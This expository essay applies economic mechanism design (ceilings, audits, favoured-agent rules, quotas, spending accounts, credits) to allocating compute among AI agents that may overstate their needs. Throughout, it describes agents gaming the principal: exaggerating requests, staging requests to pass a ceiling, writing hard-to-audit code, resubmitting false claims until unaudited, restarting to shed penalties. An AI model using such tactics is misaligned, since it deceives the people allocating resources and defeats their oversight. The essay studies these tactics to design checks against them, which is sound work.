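In a survey by Hoang and colleagues, finance chiefs named raising hurdle rates to correct for misreporting as one of their most important tools. They also relied on pay tied to the whole firm's performance and on information that was easy to verify. When they saw serious conflicts of interest within the firm, they tended to cap a division's investment at the cash it generated itself. Nearly all firms required central approval for major investments, but on average about 40% of capital spending needed no explicit approval. Hoang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, because delegation uses local knowledge and saves effort at headquarters but gives up some control.

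These answers show that firms raise hurdle rates to counter exaggeration, but not that they set them at the right level. Only 115 of the 992 firms that received the questionnaire returned it complete. Many of the finance chiefs also said that shortages of staff and other non-financial resources limited investment, and a firm short of staff might set a high hurdle even if its managers were honest.

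An older survey of Fortune 500 firms, which Rasmusen (1992) cites, shows how hard it is to tell exaggeration from error. 80% of respondents thought that revenue forecasts in capital proposals were too high, with 37% believing that this was intentional and 36% blaming inexperience.

### How honest people are about budgets

The calculation of the best ceiling assumes that agents take all the slack they can, but people often take less. In *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001), participants acted as managers who privately learned a randomly drawn cost and then reported a cost to obtain a budget. A manager could keep the difference between the two, so a purely selfish one would always have reported the highest cost that the firm would fund. Participants often reported a lower cost, and the paper concludes that a preference for honesty significantly reduced misreporting.

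They measured honesty as the percentage of the available slack that a manager left unclaimed. Suppose the principal accepts requests up to 800 GPU-hours and an agent needs 200, so the available slack is 600. If the agent asks for 500, it has claimed 300 of those 600 and is 50% honest.

This measure can reflect fairness as well as honesty, because a manager who takes less slack also leaves more for the firm. A 2008 experiment by Rankin, Schwartz and Young tried to separate the two. Managers created less slack when they had to state the project's cost as a fact than when they only proposed how to divide the earnings.

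*How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward* (Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens, 2019) found less reason to rely on honesty. Managers in the study privately observed a production cost, chose their own pay and reported to an anonymous investor. They returned more money when the report accurately showed their pay than when it showed only the total of pay and production cost. When they could label some of their pay as production cost, they did so and returned no more than when the report showed only the total. In a second experiment, managers could avoid lying by choosing the report that showed only the total, but about 70% chose the detailed report, which they could manipulate. They seemed to care more about looking trustworthy than about being honest.

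Honesty also depends on who benefits from the slack and how the firm treats the manager. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers reported less honestly when other employees shared the slack. In an experiment by Brunner and Ostermaier, some managers responded to a hurdle by reporting a cost above it even though the true cost was low enough to pass. This blocked a profitable investment and lost both sides money. When owners chose the hurdle and managers had to state the cost as a fact, managers blocked about 11% of the investments they could have blocked this way. In the GPU example, losing 11% of the fundable projects would reduce the expected gain from 160 to about 142.

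### Whether to count on honest AI agents

These experiments are weak evidence of how much slack an AI agent would leave unclaimed. People may hold back because they dislike lying or want to look fair. A language model's restraint depends on its training and its prompt, so it could be more or less honest than a person, and an update could change how honest it is. Averages across people are also a poor guide to a thousand copies of one model, which may all exaggerate in the same way. Zhou and his co-authors found that models raised their stated confidence when they benefited from being selected, which is a reason for caution, though the study tested claims about answers and not requests for compute.

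The example shows what the principal would gain by relying on honesty. Suppose agents leave a fraction h of the available slack unclaimed. With a ceiling of c, a funded agent could claim c / 2 in slack on average but leaves hc / 2 of it unclaimed, so the principal's expected gain is c × (800 − c + hc / 2) / 1,000. The best ceiling is then 800 / (2 − h), which rises from 400 for completely selfish agents to 533 for agents that leave half the slack unclaimed and 800 for perfectly honest ones.

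| Ceiling | Expected gain if agents take all the slack | Expected gain if they leave half |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 160 | 200 |
| 533 | 142 | 213 |
| 800 | 0 | 160 |

A principal that expects 50% honesty and raises the ceiling to 533 gains an extra 13 GPU-hours if it is right and loses 18 if the agents are selfish. Unless it has good evidence that they are honest, it should keep the ceiling at 400, where it still benefits from any honesty it finds.

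### When the agents' needs change

To set the ceiling, the principal must know how likely different compute needs are, though some errors about this do no harm. For a result worth 800 GPU-hours, the best ceiling is 400 whether needs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 600 or anything from 0 to 2,000. But if a new model is so efficient that no project needs more than 200, the principal should lower the ceiling to 200 and gain 600 per project. Keeping it at 400 would give away 200 GPU-hours per project without funding any more projects.

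The opposite can happen when agents take on harder work. If needs now range from 400 to 1,400, a ceiling of 400 funds almost nothing, while a ceiling of 600 would give an expected gain of 40.

When every funded agent asks for 400 GPU-hours, whether its work takes 50 or 390, the principal may not notice a change in needs from the requests alone. Usage records don't help much if agents spend their surplus on other things. The principal could ask for true needs and promise 400 to everyone below the ceiling, but agents would again have a reason to exaggerate if they expected the principal to use their answers to lower the next ceiling. A rise in the share of refused requests does suggest that needs have grown.

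### Keeping the ceiling in place

Suppose an agent truthfully asks for 600 GPU-hours. The principal would gain 200 by approving the request and nothing by refusing it. But if agents learn that the principal approves such requests, those that need only 250 will also ask for 600. The principal will then have the same reason to approve a request for 700, and if it always approves, requests will rise towards 800 and its gain will disappear.

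Zhang (1997), in *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment and the Disciplinary Role of Voluntary Capital Rationing*, argues that both high hurdle rates and fixed budgets need something to stop the firm from investing more later. A fixed budget has an advantage here because the firm must first bear the cost of raising more capital. A principal could create a similar obstacle by renting only as much compute as it has budgeted for, or by committing the rest to other users, since idle GPUs make it harder for their owner to refuse further requests.

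An agent can also get past a ceiling by asking for compute in stages. If it needs 600 GPU-hours, it can accept 400, use them all and return for another 200. By then the principal can get a result worth 800 for only 200 more, so it has a strong reason to agree, even though its total spending will exceed the ceiling.

Baiman, Heinle and Saouma study two-stage projects and find that the firm should commit at the start to rules for both stages. It refuses some profitable projects in the first stage. In the second, depending on the manager's earlier report, it abandons some projects that are still worth finishing and completes others that are not. The threat of abandonment works because the manager enjoys slack gradually, as with a lavish office, and loses the rest if the project ends early. A principal could get the same effect by releasing compute in instalments, provided the agent can't use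 up its surplus before the principal stops the project. The principal would still have to abandon some projects worth finishing, unless it could lift the ceiling after an audit confirmed the agent's need.

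## Auditing claims before or after funding

An audit lets the principal lift the ceiling for one agent without lifting it for all. It might be a short pilot run, a review of the agent's code or a replication of an earlier result that the proposal builds on. All of these use compute or staff time, so the principal wants to audit only as often as it must to keep agents from gaining by lying.

### How often to audit

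Suppose the principal audits some claims at random, and an audit always reveals whether a claim is true. An agent that lies keeps its gain if it escapes the audit and pays a penalty if it doesn't. Lying doesn't pay on average if

audit rate ≥ gain / (gain + penalty)

If a false claim would win an agent its private benefit of 20 points and the penalty is 60, the principal must audit at least 20 / 80, or a quarter, of all claims to deter lying. A liar then has a 75% chance of gaining 20 and a 25% chance of losing 60, so it gains nothing on average. With a penalty of 20, the principal must audit half of all claims. If a liar loses nothing except the grant it lied to get, the principal must audit every claim.

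The gain in this formula is what an agent gets by lying minus what it gets by being honest. An agent that would have some chance of a grant by being honest gains less by lying, so the principal can audit it less often.

Economists call this problem costly state verification, a term from a 1979 article by Townsend about one principal and one agent who can pay each other. The model fits debt well, because a lender can leave a borrower alone while she pays what she owes and inspect her accounts only if she says she can't. Townsend's audits were deterministic, meaning that the principal either always or never audited a given report (Li 2017, *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*). Border and Sobel (1987) and Mookherjee and Png (1989) allowed random audits. With a penalty of 60, random audits save the principal three-quarters of the cost of auditing every claim.

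### Asking to exceed a limit

*The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) brought audits into capital budgeting. In its model, as Malenko summarises it, headquarters gives a manager a spending limit. She can ask for more, but the request may trigger an audit.

In the earlier example of a result worth 800 GPU-hours, with needs spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, the best ceiling was 400 and the principal's expected gain was 160. Suppose the principal audits every request above a limit, granting exactly the amount requested if the agent needs it and nothing if the agent exaggerated. Agents that need less than the limit still receive the whole limit without an audit.

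| Cost of an audit (GPU-hours) | Limit without an audit | Largest request worth approving | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 760 | 290 |
| 100 | 100 | 700 | 250 |
| 200 | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| 400 or more | 400 | 400 | 160 |

The best limit here equals the number of GPU-hours an audit uses, which is 100. Raising the limit from 100 to 101 has a 10% chance of losing one hour, because any agent whose need is already below the limit gets an extra hour. There is also a 0.1% chance that the agent's need falls within that extra hour, which spares the principal an audit and saves 100 hours. Each effect averages 0.1 GPU-hours, so they cancel out.

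Harris and Raviv (1998), in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, find the same pattern in a model with several projects. Headquarters delegates more when investigating proposals is more expensive, because delegating saves on investigations. In their 1996 model, firms can still invest too little when capital is highly productive and too much when it is not. Malenko extends the approach to a long series of projects by combining audits with a running account.

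### The favoured-agent mechanism

When several agents compete for one block of compute, the principal could audit the highest claim and fund that project if the claim is true, so no agent could gain by lying. If there are three agents and each project is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points, the best project is worth 75 points on average. If an audit reduces that by 8 points, the principal is left with 67.

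Ben-Porath and colleagues found a rule that does better. Before reading any reports, the principal chooses one agent to favour and sets a threshold. The principal then subtracts the cost of auditing each agent from the value that agent reports. If no other agent's net value exceeds the threshold, the favoured agent gets the block without an audit. Otherwise, the principal audits the agent with the highest net value, which may be the favoured agent, and gives it the block if it told the truth. If it lied, the block goes to another agent.

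No agent can gain by lying under this rule:

- If no rival exceeds the threshold, the favoured agent gets the block whatever it reports. If a rival does exceed it, the favoured agent can win only by passing an audit.
- Any other agent can win only by passing an audit, so a false claim never gets it the block.

This holds whatever the other agents' values are, so an agent has no reason to guess them. Ben-Porath and his co-authors prove that when agents' values are independent and the principal can't use payments, every optimal mechanism is either a favoured-agent mechanism or a random choice among equally good favoured-agent mechanisms.

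### Setting the threshold

Suppose C is the favoured agent and a rival reports 40. The principal can give C the block without an audit, or spend 8 points on an audit to find out which project is better. Auditing improves the choice only if C's project is worth less than 40, which happens 40% of the time. C's project is then worth 20 on average, so switching to the rival gains an average of 20. The expected gain from auditing is 0.4 × 20 = 8, which equals the audit cost. The principal should therefore audit if a rival reports more than 40 and give C the block otherwise. Ben-Porath and colleagues state the threshold after subtracting the audit cost, as 40 − 8 = 32.

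In their general formula, the report that triggers an audit is the number t* for which

average of max(value, t*) − average value = audit cost

where "value" is the favoured agent's value. For values spread evenly from 0 to 100, the left side equals t*² / 200, which is 8 when t* is 40. The formula depends only on how likely the favoured agent is to have a value below t*. The chance that its project is worth 95 rather than 70 makes no difference.

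With the usual values of 80, 60 and 40 for A, B and C, A and B both report more than 40, so the principal audits A, confirms the 80 and funds A. Net of the audit, the principal gets 72 points, compared with 60 from the lottery. If B claimed 100, the principal would audit B, find a value of 60 and give B nothing. If A and B were worth only 35 and 30, C would get the block without an audit, even if its own project were worth 10.

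The mechanism averages 67.6 points over all possible values, barely more than the 67 from always auditing the highest claim. Favouring an agent helps more when each audit deducts more points. If an audit deducts 20 points, the mechanism averages 59 and always auditing the highest claim averages 55.

As with a ceiling, the principal must stick to the rule, even though its audits never find a lie and skipping one would save 8 points.

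### What an audit costs in compute

A block of 1,000 GPU-hours produces 50 points on average if the principal allocates it at random. At that rate, an audit that uses 160 GPU-hours takes up compute that would otherwise have produced 8 points.

| Audit | GPU-hours | Cost in points | Rival report that triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review by another model | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Pilot run | 160 | 8 | 40 |
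| Long pilot run | 360 | 18 | 60 |
| Replication as large as the project | 1,000 | 50 | None |

The GPU-hours are illustrative, and the table assumes that every audit is perfect. If checking a claim takes as much compute as the grant, the principal should give the block to the favoured agent without asking anyone for a report.

A code review takes few resources, but it may confirm only part of what the agent knows. It can show that a training program does what the proposal describes, but not that the agent has good reason to expect a large improvement. According to Ben-Porath and his co-authors, the principal should then ignore the claims it can't check and judge each project by its expected value given the claims it can check.

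The principal may also have its own use for the block, such as renting it out. If that use is worth 45 points, the principal should keep the block unless an agent reports more than 45 + 8 = 53 and passes an audit. If the use is worth less than 32 points, the mechanism doesn't change.

### Which agent to favour

If the agents are alike, the principal can favour any of them or draw one at random. Otherwise, it should calculate t* minus the audit cost for each agent and favour the one with the highest result. Agents score higher if their projects tend to be good, if the value of their projects is predictable, or if their audit cost is high. The principal audits the favoured agent least, but that agent doesn't necessarily win often. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, it gets the prize only slightly more than 1% of the time, because its rival has a low audit cost and nearly always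 reports a value above the threshold.

This gives agents a reason to make themselves hard to audit. Suppose A and B cost 8 points to audit, and C writes such tangled code that auditing it costs 18. C's t* is then 60. Subtracting the audit cost leaves 42, compared with 32 for A and B, so the principal should now favour C, and A and B must report more than 50 to trigger an audit. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that a principal may need to modify the mechanism if agents can influence these costs. With AI agents, the principal could require every proposal to run in a standard environment, or rule out difficulty of checking as a reason to favour an agent.

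### When the principal doesn't know the distribution

To set the trigger at 40, the principal had to know how likely each value was. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2022) looks for the rule with the highest average payoff under the least favourable distribution that fits what the principal knows. A favoured-agent mechanism is still among the best rules, but the principal chooses the favoured agent and the threshold differently.

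Suppose A's project is worth between 30 and 80 points and B's between 10 and 100. If the principal knows only these ranges, it should favour A, whose minimum is higher, and set the threshold at that minimum, 30. If an audit costs 8 points, B triggers one by reporting more than 38.

Suppose the principal also knows that A's projects are worth at least 50 on average and B's at least 40. It should still favour A, but the threshold depends on whether the two values are independent. If they are, the threshold is 50 and B must report more than 58. If they might be related, B's good ideas might appear just when A has even better ones, so the threshold rises to 80, the most A's project could be worth, and B must report more than 88.

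Neither the favoured agent nor the threshold depends on the cost of an audit, though the principal still subtracts that cost from the reports. This caution can reduce the principal's average payoff only slightly. Suppose three agents' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but the principal knows only that they are independent and average 50. It then audits above 58 and earns 66.9 points on average. If it knew the distribution, it would audit above 40 and earn 67.6.

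*Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (Chen, Hu and Yang, 2022) shows that a principal who knows only the averages can get the best guarantee without audits by funding the agent with the highest average. In the same example, the principal always earns 50 under that rule. Many rules share the best guarantee, so Bayrak and colleagues also require that no other rule do at least as well under every possible distribution and better under some.

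### Auditing after funding

Some claims are hard to check until the project has run. By then the agent has had some of the benefit of the compute, and the principal can take back only the rest. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies this case. In its model, the principal learns the funded project's true value at no cost and can then destroy a fixed share of the agent's private benefit if the agent lied.

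Suppose an agent that overstates its project's value keeps half the benefit if it wins, and the principal funds the highest claim. An agent whose project is worth 20 will almost never win by telling the truth, but if it claims 100, it has a reasonable chance of winning and keeping half the benefit. Agents with poor projects therefore claim 100, and those with better projects have to do the same, so the principal is again choosing at random.

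If the penalty takes half of what a liar wins, the principal must give the worst project at least half the best project's chance of winning to deter lying. An agent with the worst project then does at least as well by being honest, because lying would at most double its chance of winning but halve what it keeps. With a 90% penalty, the worst project needs only a tenth of the best project's chance.

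With a 50% penalty and values spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best rule is a shortlist. Each agent says whether its project is worth more than 58.6 points. If there are three agents, the principal shortlists every agent that says yes and each of the others with a 46% chance, then picks the winner at random from the shortlist. If the shortlist is empty, it picks from all three. On average, an agent whose project is worth more than 58.6 points wins 47% of the time, and one whose project is worth less wins 24% of the time. If agents A, B and C have projects worth 80, 60 and 40 points, A and B are always shortlisted and C sometimes is, so the principal earns about 65 points on average.

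A heavier penalty lets the principal distinguish more finely between agents. With three agents and a 90% penalty, the best rule accepts only claims from 50 to 84, funds the highest, and breaks ties at random. An agent whose project is worth less than 50 claims 50 without penalty, and one whose project is worth more than 84 claims 84. An agent with a project worth 20 wins 8.5% of the time. If it claimed 84, it would win 85% of the time but keep only a tenth of the benefit, so it would be no better off on average.

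As the number of agents grows, the permitted range of claims shrinks until only a yes-or-no shortlist remains. With a 90% penalty, this happens at six agents. Beyond that point, more agents don't help the principal, though a duplicate entry would help the agent that submitted it. With a 50% penalty, the principal earns 58.6 points on average whether it has two agents or two thousand. In a large group, the best project is probably excellent, but the principal can't favour it strongly without tempting the other agents to lie.

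### Costly audits and limited penalties together

Li combines the two models, so that each audit costs something and a liar loses only part of its private benefit. A weaker penalty means more frequent audits. The effective cost of an audit is its actual cost divided by the share of the benefit that a liar loses, so an audit that costs 8 has an effective cost of 16 when the penalty is 50%.

If the effective cost is at least the difference in value between the best possible project and an average one, the principal should hold a lottery and audit nobody. Here that difference is 100 − 50 = 50 points, so audits that cost 8 points are not worth running if the penalty is 16% or less.

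The following table gives the best rule for three agents with values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and what the principal earns on average after paying for audits.

| Audit cost | Share of benefit a liar loses | Best rule | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits possible | – | Lottery | 50 |
| 8 | 50% | Shortlist with a bar of 70 | 54.4 |
| 0 | 50% | Shortlist with a bar of 59 | 58.6 |
| 8 | 90% | Claims from 52 to 90 | 66.6 |
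| 8 | 100% | Favoured agent | 67.6 |
| 0 | 90% | Claims from 50 to 84 | 73.2 |

If the principal knew the values, it would earn 75 points. When audits cost 8 points, reducing the penalty from 100% to 90% lowers the principal's earnings by only 1 point, while reducing it from 90% to 50% lowers them by another 12.

The best rule again depends on the number of agents. With an audit cost of 8 and a 90% penalty, the best rule sets no upper limit on claims for two agents, sets one for three to five, and uses a shortlist for six or more. When there is an upper limit, the principal always audits a winner that claimed the maximum, sometimes audits one in the middle of the range, and never audits one that claimed the minimum. Li also considers two groups of agents, one of which tends to have better projects. If there are enough agents, the principal should ignore the weaker group.

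For compute, the penalty depends largely on when the audit finishes. Suppose the principal releases the 1,000 GPU-hours gradually, and the agent's private benefit grows evenly as it uses them. If the audit finishes after 100 GPU-hours, the principal can still withhold 90% of the benefit. After 500, it can withhold half. After 840, it can withhold only 16% and might as well allocate the compute by lottery. An early check on a project in progress can therefore be more useful than a thorough replication at the end.

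### A fixed number of audits

A principal may have a fixed capacity for audits, such as a few human reviewers or part of its cluster reserved for pilot runs, instead of paying for each one. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies a principal with several identical grants and fewer audits than grants. The principal can't simply give the grants to the agents with the highest claims, because an agent with a poor project could make a high claim and hope not to be audited.

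In their two-stage solution, the principal awards some grants on merit, audits as many of the winners as it can, and distributes the remaining grants by lottery. The lottery gives agents with poor projects a high enough chance of funding that they have no reason to lie.

One of their examples has three agents, two grants and one audit. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best rule has cutoffs of about 35 and 45. An agent that reports more than 45 wins on merit if its report is among the top two. An agent that reports between 35 and 45 wins on merit only if its report is the highest. The principal audits one merit winner, chosen at random, and any grant left over goes into the lottery. Every agent has at least a 35% chance of a grant, however poor its project.

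Together, the two funded projects are worth 122 points on average, compared with 100 if the principal chose at random and 125 if it knew every value. A single audit therefore recovers nearly 90% of what the principal loses by not knowing the values.

Unlike the favoured-agent mechanism, this one works only if agents don't know each other's reports. With projects worth 80, 60 and 40, A and B win on merit and nothing is left for the lottery. If C knew this in advance, it would have nothing to lose by claiming 100, and it might escape the audit. The principal should keep reports secret until every agent has submitted one, which may be difficult if the agents share a workspace.

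### Penalties for agents that can restart

An audit before funding can deter an agent that exists for only one task, because an agent caught lying doesn't get the block of compute. The favoured-agent mechanism needs no other penalty, so it suits such agents, provided that they can't submit the same false claim again after failing an audit.

An agent can evade random audits by resubmitting a false claim until it goes unaudited. If the principal audits a quarter of claims and the agent can restart with a clean record each time it is caught, the claim has a 98% chance of escaping an audit within three attempts. To prevent this, the principal could keep a record of failed proposals and reject close copies, whichever agent submits them.

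An audit after funding works only if the principal still has something to take away. Excluding the agent from future grants has little effect if its operator can replace it with a new copy with no link to the old one. The penalty then has to apply to something that outlasts the agent, such as the account of the team that runs it. The principal could also withhold unspent compute or require a deposit of credits with each proposal.

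A deposit also reduces the auditing needed before funding. Suppose each team deposits 60 credits, worth one point each, and loses them if an audit exposes a lie. If a team's private benefit is 20 points, the principal needs to audit only a quarter of the claims it would otherwise audit. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that this has the same effect on the choice of winner as cutting the audit cost from 8 points to 2. The trigger falls from 40 to 20, and the average gain with three agents rises from 67.6 points to 73.

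That calculation assumes every agent has a private benefit of 20. If one agent's benefit is 40, the principal has to audit its claims 40% of the time to deter it. A principal that doesn't know the private benefits must plan for the largest one it considers likely.

Deposits can also punish honest agents if an audit can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. A pilot run may fail even though the agent had good reason to expect success. If the agent's team then loses the deposit, agents with promising but uncertain projects may stop applying. The principal should check what the agent knew when it made the claim, for example by comparing the proposal with the agent's earlier experimental logs.

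The principal could also apply the penalty during training, where both the gain from lying and the penalty are measured in reward. If it audits a quarter of proposals and the penalty for a detected lie is three times the gain from an undetected one, lying earns nothing on average, so training shouldn't reinforce it. A principal that accepts proposals from other people's agents can't do this, because it doesn't control their training. If the audits miss some kinds of lie, training may teach the agent to tell those.

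## Budgets that carry over from one proposal to the next

A principal that deals with the same agent repeatedly can give it a budget of claims, so that each claim leaves less for later ones. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein 2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007) shows that this can bring the principal close to the decisions it would make if it knew everything the agents know, if the same kind of decision comes up many times and the principal knows how often each kind of case occurs. The principal needs no payments or audits, but the decisions it is trying to match must be efficient from the agents' own point of view.

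### Three labels for ten proposals

Suppose an agent submits ten proposals that each need 1,000 GPU-hours. The principal knows from experience that about three in ten are worth 80 points and the rest are worth 40. The agent gets a private benefit of 20 points from any funded project, plus 5% of the project's value, so it gains 24 from a good project and 22 from a poor one. If the principal funds every proposal the agent calls "high value", the agent will call all ten high value.

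Now suppose the agent must use the label exactly three times. It loses 2 points for each label it moves from a good proposal to a poor one, so if three of its proposals are good, it does best to label those three.

The size of the private benefit doesn't affect this choice. In the auction, an agent with a large private benefit could outbid one with a better project. Under a quota, an agent only compares its own proposals, so the benefit can be 20 or 40 as long as it is the same for all of them. But the agent does need some stake in the results. With a flat benefit of 20 and no share of the value, it would gain 60 whichever three proposals it labelled, so it would have no reason to choose the good ones.

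Jackson and Sonnenschein illustrate the idea with two voters who must choose between two options. A single vote can't show how strongly each voter feels, because both would claim to feel strongly. With two separate decisions, each voter can say which one matters more, and neither gains by lying about that.

The method also works when agents compete. If three agents with the same odds each submit one proposal per round for a single block, a lottery earns the principal 52 points on average. At least one proposal is good in about 66% of rounds, so a principal that could always recognise a good one would average 66 points. With quotas over enough rounds, the principal's average would come close to 66. Jackson and Sonnenschein also prove that an agent that is as truthful as its quota allows gets close to its intended payoff whatever the other agents do.

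### When the proposals don't fit the quota

If an agent must label exactly three of every ten projects "high value", it will usually have to mislabel some, even if it wants to be honest. When each project has a 30% chance of being good, exactly three in ten will be good only 27% of the time. An agent with two good projects must label a poor one "high value", and an agent with four must leave a good one unlabelled.

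| Proposals under one quota | Average number of forced lies | Share of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 11.6 | 1.2% |

The share falls with the square root of the number of proposals, so it drops to about a tenth when there are a hundred times as many proposals. Jackson and Sonnenschein give the same rate for their general mechanism.

An agent can lie more often when it has more labels to assign. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the original theorem on this point. Suppose an agent has two high-value projects and one medium one, but must call one "high", one "medium" and one "low". It could meet this quota with one lie, by calling a high-value project "low". If that project would fail on a small grant, the agent may prefer to tell two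 lies, calling it "medium" and the medium project "low". With three labels, an agent may lie up to twice as often as the quota requires, but the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of proposals grows.

When proposals arrive one at a time, the budget works only if the agent is also patient. Suppose it values a gain from its next proposal 10% less than the same gain now. Labelling a poor project today brings it 22 points. Saving the label for a project that is certain to be good brings 24 points later, which are worth only 21.6 now. The agent therefore labels its first three proposals, good or bad. Jackson and Sonnenschein's result for proposals that arrive over time requires agents that discount the future very little.

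### An account that refills

Malenko deals with impatience by making an unspent budget grow. Projects in his model arrive at random and only the division manager sees them, so headquarters gives her a spending account and refills it at a set rate. She pays for small projects from the account without approval. If a project deserves more than a certain amount, she can pass it to headquarters, which audits it and, if her claim is true, pays for all of it. If the claim is false, headquarters empties her account and never funds her again. Headquarters loses nothing by making this threat in the model, because audits are perfect and an honest manager never suffers the penalty.

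The account removes the motive to overspend because the manager gets the same private benefit from every dollar, whenever she spends it. Suppose an agent gains 0.02 points per GPU-hour and discounts the future by 10% a week. Spending 100 GPU-hours now gives it 2 points. If it saves them and the balance grows by 10%, it can spend 110 next week and gain 2.2 points, which are worth 2 points today. So it has no reason to spend early on a poor project, unlike the agent with three labels.

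The principal's large grants also give the agent a private benefit, and they cost it nothing from its account. The refill must therefore be smaller by the amount the agent expects from them:

weekly refill = discount rate × remaining balance − expected audited funding per week

Cheaper audits mean that the principal funds more projects directly, so the account should refill more slowly.

### Four weeks of requests

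Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 GPU-hours, discounts the future by 10% a week, and must send any project above 600 GPU-hours to the principal for an audit. Each week there is a 2.5% chance of a project that needs 800 GPU-hours, so expected audited funding is 20 GPU-hours a week. This example fixes the audit threshold and the size of audited grants, which vary with the agent's balance in Malenko's model.

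| Week | Opening balance | What arrives | Who pays | Balance after spending | Refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | A project that needs 300 | The agent | 700 | 50 |
| 2 | 750 | A project that needs 800 | The principal, after an audit | 750 | 55 |
| 3 | 805 | A project that needs 405 | The agent | 400 | 20 |
| 4 | 420 | A project that needs 500 | – | – | – |

In week 4, the agent has only 420 GPU-hours left, which is too few for the project, and the project is too small to pass to the principal. The agent must run a smaller version or give up the project, however good it is. If the agent claims that the project needs 700 GPU-hours, the audit exposes the lie and the agent loses its remaining balance.

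The week 2 project doesn't change the balance because the audit already removes any gain from exaggerating. Deducting GPU-hours from the account as well would only leave fewer for later projects. Each additional GPU-hour in the account does less good than the one before, so lowering the balance does more harm than raising it by the same amount does good. Headquarters therefore changes the balance only when it needs to.

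That reasoning also determines which projects to audit. An audit costs the same regardless of the project's size. Without an audit, the manager invests less in the current project and has less left for the next ones, and both losses grow with the project's size. Headquarters should therefore audit a sufficiently large project even when the account could cover the project.

If headquarters has a cheap audit that is sometimes inconclusive and an expensive one that is certain, it uses the cheap one for medium-sized projects and the expensive one for the largest. When the cheap audit is inconclusive, the manager may have to pay part of the cost from her account. With AI agents, a code review could serve as the first kind of audit and a pilot run as the second.

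### Weak points of the account

In *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets*, an earlier version of the same work, Malenko (2010) calls the budget an "empire-building account". The account limits the total private benefit a manager can get, so she doesn't care when she spends it or on what. Malenko then assumes that she makes the choices headquarters would prefer. An AI agent that is equally indifferent might pick projects for an unrelated reason, such as which came first in its prompt. Even a small stake in the results would give it a reason to choose well.

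The manager is no longer indifferent if she prefers some kinds of project to others. If an agent gains 0.03 points per GPU-hour from exploratory research and 0.02 from fixing errors, it will overspend on research. Malenko suggests a separate budget for each category, which may explain why companies often keep research spending separate from other investment.

In Malenko's model, once the account balance reaches an upper limit, headquarters stops refilling it and pays the manager cash instead. An agent with no use for cash would then gain nothing by waiting, so it would spend on whatever came up. Annual budgets have a similar weakness, since managers who would lose unspent money tend to spend heavily near the end of the year. These "use-it-or-lose-it" budgets are not optimal in the model, though Malenko argues that they are a natural choice when headquarters is unsure of the manager's preferences.

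The balance also affects which projects go ahead. The manager has to pass up good projects after funding several in quick succession, and she can overspend on mediocre ones after a quiet period. Headquarters accepts these distortions to avoid auditing everything. If audits were free, it would approve each project itself. Malenko mentions a textile plant in India where the plant manager needed his superior's approval for even minor spending. The superior lived next door, so checking probably took little effort.

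Headquarters must refuse to top up an empty account, just as it must refuse requests above a ceiling. Malenko finds that an account can still work if the two sides can renegotiate, but headquarters should make it smaller.

### When the principal can see results

In the basic account, headquarters never learns what a project was worth. Malenko also considers projects that either succeed or fail, where some of the successes are visible immediately. In this version, headquarters adds to the account after a visible success and deducts from it otherwise.

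Suppose a principal deducts the compute each project uses, then adds 150 GPU-hours if the project succeeds or deducts another 100 if it fails. These adjustments for success and failure average 0.6 × 150 − 0.4 × 100 = +50 GPU-hours for a project with a 60% chance of success, and −50 for one with a 20% chance. This gives the agent a reason to prefer promising projects, which it lacked under the plain account.

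Some successes take years to show, and at first the principal can't tell them from failures. Deductions then penalise agents for good long-term work. The fewer successes the principal can see early, the less it should rely on these adjustments. If it can see none early, the plain account, without adjustments, is best.

### Credits at Google Brain

Spending accounts and report quotas both limit what one agent can do over time. Credits also make agents compete with each other for compute. Each agent gets a starting budget and bids from it in every round, so a high bid now leaves less for later. Economists call such credits an artificial currency. The earlier *Overcoming Incentive Constraints* used fixed quotas, and *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) applies the same principle to priority lanes on highways, where a driver can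 call a trip urgent on only a limited number of days.

Credits can be slow to reach a good allocation. According to *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024), earlier research found that the shortfall from the ideal allocation shrinks no faster than the square root of the agents' discount per round. At that rate, cutting the shortfall to a tenth would require cutting the discount from 1% to 0.01%. Other mechanisms approach the ideal allocation faster under the same assumptions.

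Google Brain, formerly one of Google's two main AI labs, gave its researchers credits of this kind. Each researcher used them to buy chip time at prices that moved with demand, according to the Bloomberg article on Google's compute shortage, which Advisor Perspectives republished in May 2026. This system was separate from the 2009 auctions, in which whole engineering teams traded. Anna Goldie, a former researcher, recalled that colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

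Pooling let a group run an experiment that no member had enough credits to run alone, which is useful if the group agrees on its best idea. But it also makes spending credits today less likely to reduce what a researcher can spend later. A researcher who spends a sleeping colleague's credits gives up nothing unless the colleague later asks for the favour back. The practice also suggests that idle credits lost much of their value, since few people would otherwise have given them away so freely. For AI agents, a principal could ban transfers or treat the whole team as one account.

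In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but the pool shrinks while the company trains a large model. Researchers who want more compute now compete to persuade their leaders instead of limiting their own requests. Andrew Dai, who left to found a startup, said they favour short-term questions that might contribute to the next version of Gemini, because leaders find these easier to justify.

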